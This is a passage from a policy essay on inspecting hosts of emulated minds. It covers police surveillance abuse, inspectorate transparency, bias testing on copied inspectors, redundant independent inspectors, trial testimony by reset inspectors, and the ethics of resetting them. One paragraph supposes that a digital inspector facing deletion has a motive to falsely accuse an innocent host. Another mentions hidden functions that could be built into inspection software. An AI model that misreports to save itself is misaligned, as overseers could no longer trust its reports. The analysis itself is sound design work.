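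Police already use surveillance systems for purposes that have little to do with the crimes that justify them. Maass (2025), in *How Cops Are Using Flock Safety's ALPR Network To Surveil Protesters*, reports that over ten months more than 50 American agencies ran hundreds of protest-related searches on a national network of number-plate cameras. Secrecy makes this harder to control. Koningisor (2025), in *Coopting Privacy*, argues that American police gain access to private information through exemptions in privacy laws, then use the privacy exceptions in public records laws as a pretext to hide their own activities. An inspectorate could likewise cite Mara's privacy to avoid saying how many hosts had failed an inspection.

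The inspectorate should be separate from the police and publish the question it asks, the number of visits and the results. A tamper-evident log of inspections would let outsiders check that nobody had secretly asked another question. These limits would not stop a government determined to abolish them. A country that cannot trust its courts or legislature might be safer confining inspections to large commercial hosts, even though some abuse on private machines would continue.

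Inspectors may also come to favour the companies they inspect, or take bribes. Copying makes this more dangerous, because if one digital inspector has a bias, every copy has it. Hanson suggests in *Rules* that tests on split spurs could reveal unconscious bias. For example, an agency could show two copies of an inspector the same evidence under different company names and see whether their answers differ.

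Another safeguard is to use inspectors from several independent bodies and let any one of them raise the alarm. If three inspectors each detect 80 per cent of abuse and their mistakes are unrelated, at least one of them will detect 99.2 per cent. The false alarm rate also rises, from 1 per cent for each inspector to about 3 per cent for the three together. Three copies of the same inspector shown the same evidence would add almost nothing over one, since they would usually make the same mistakes.

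The host may also be far better at software than the regulator. Bostrom and Shulman discuss this problem for programs that enforce treaties, and suggest that the less expert side design the program and the more expert side check it. Here, the regulator would build the inspector and the host would check it for hidden functions, such as a way to steal the host's trade secrets. This fails if the regulator cannot build a good enough inspector.

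### Questioning a witness who has forgotten

If the inspector reports a crime and the case goes to trial, the host's lawyers will want to question the inspector. In *Melendez-Diaz v. Massachusetts* (2009), the US Supreme Court held that prosecutors could not rely on a laboratory certificate alone to prove that a substance was cocaine, because the defendant had a right to question the analyst. A digital inspector's signed statement that a crime occurred would probably meet the same objection.

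A court can sometimes admit a witness's earlier statement even if he has since forgotten the event. In *United States v. Owens* (1988), a prison guard who had suffered a serious head injury in an attack named his attacker while in hospital. At trial he could remember making the identification and feeling the blows, but not seeing who had attacked him. The Supreme Court accepted the identification because the defence could question him and draw attention to his poor memory. An inspector reset to its state before the visit would be a worse witness than the guard because it would not remember making the report, and a spur that had ended could not testify.

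The inspector should forget what it saw only if it reports no crime. If it reports one, the agency should preserve the inspector with its memories, and the judge could hear any private information in closed court. The states the inspector sealed as evidence would matter more than its opinion, because the defence could have its own expert examine them.

A host that has passed 50 inspections might also argue that they show its innocence, and the prosecutor cannot ask the inspectors what they overlooked. The court needs to know how often such inspectors detect abuse in tests. The agency could test them on recorded data from emulations who had volunteered to feel mild pain, although the results may be a poor guide to how well the inspectors detect torture.

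### Whether resetting the inspector is a wrong

If the inspector is an emulated person, returning her to her earlier state after the inspection erases her memories of it, as the host erased Mara's. An inspector who worked for 100 subjective hours in six minutes would lose more than the 40 hours that Mara lost, and she might have spent much of that time examining other people's distress. Hanson's spur would be deleted instead. That would be ordinary in the society he imagines, where most emulations are temporary copies that are deleted after a short task, according to the summary of *The Age of Em*.

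Shulman explains why some people might accept this. Someone who cares mainly about psychological similarity may think being deleted and replaced by last night's copy is no worse than forgetting a night of drinking. He cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers thought, or leaned towards thinking, that a person survives if a machine destroys her body and builds an identical one elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought she dies. But he notes that the survey question was about a person's own successor, not a copy who shares only her past. An inspector who believes the reset will kill her might still agree to it, as a soldier may risk death for a cause.

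Unlike Mara, the inspector consents, but her consent does not settle whether her treatment is acceptable. She agrees before she knows what she will see. After finding something troubling but lawful, she may want to remember it, or she may not want to end. An agency could also engineer her agreement, as a host could engineer Mara's. Shulman describes training emulations to be more willing to sacrifice themselves. If an agency mistreated inspectors trained this way, they would also forget the mistreatment.

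Hanson's arrangement also deletes a spur only if she finds nothing illegal, so a spur who wants to live has a reason to accuse an innocent host. The agency should treat all its inspectors the same way, whatever they report. It could archive them instead of deleting them, but at the low estimate of 1.3 petabytes per person, 10,000 inspections a year would require 13,000 petabytes of new storage annually. The archive would also contain the private information that the inspectors were supposed to forget.

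Using ordinary software avoids most of these difficulties if the software is not conscious. Bostrom and Shulman think it is unclear whether existing AI systems are conscious to some degree, but resetting a language model is less worrying than resetting a copied human. Software may be easier to fool than an emulated inspector about what a person is feeling, so an agency could use it for routine checks and ask an emulated volunteer to examine only the cases the software could not resolve. Her visits should be short, and she should be able to refuse the reset at the end. If she refuses, the agency can bind her to secrecy, as it would a human inspector, and let her go on living with her memories intact.
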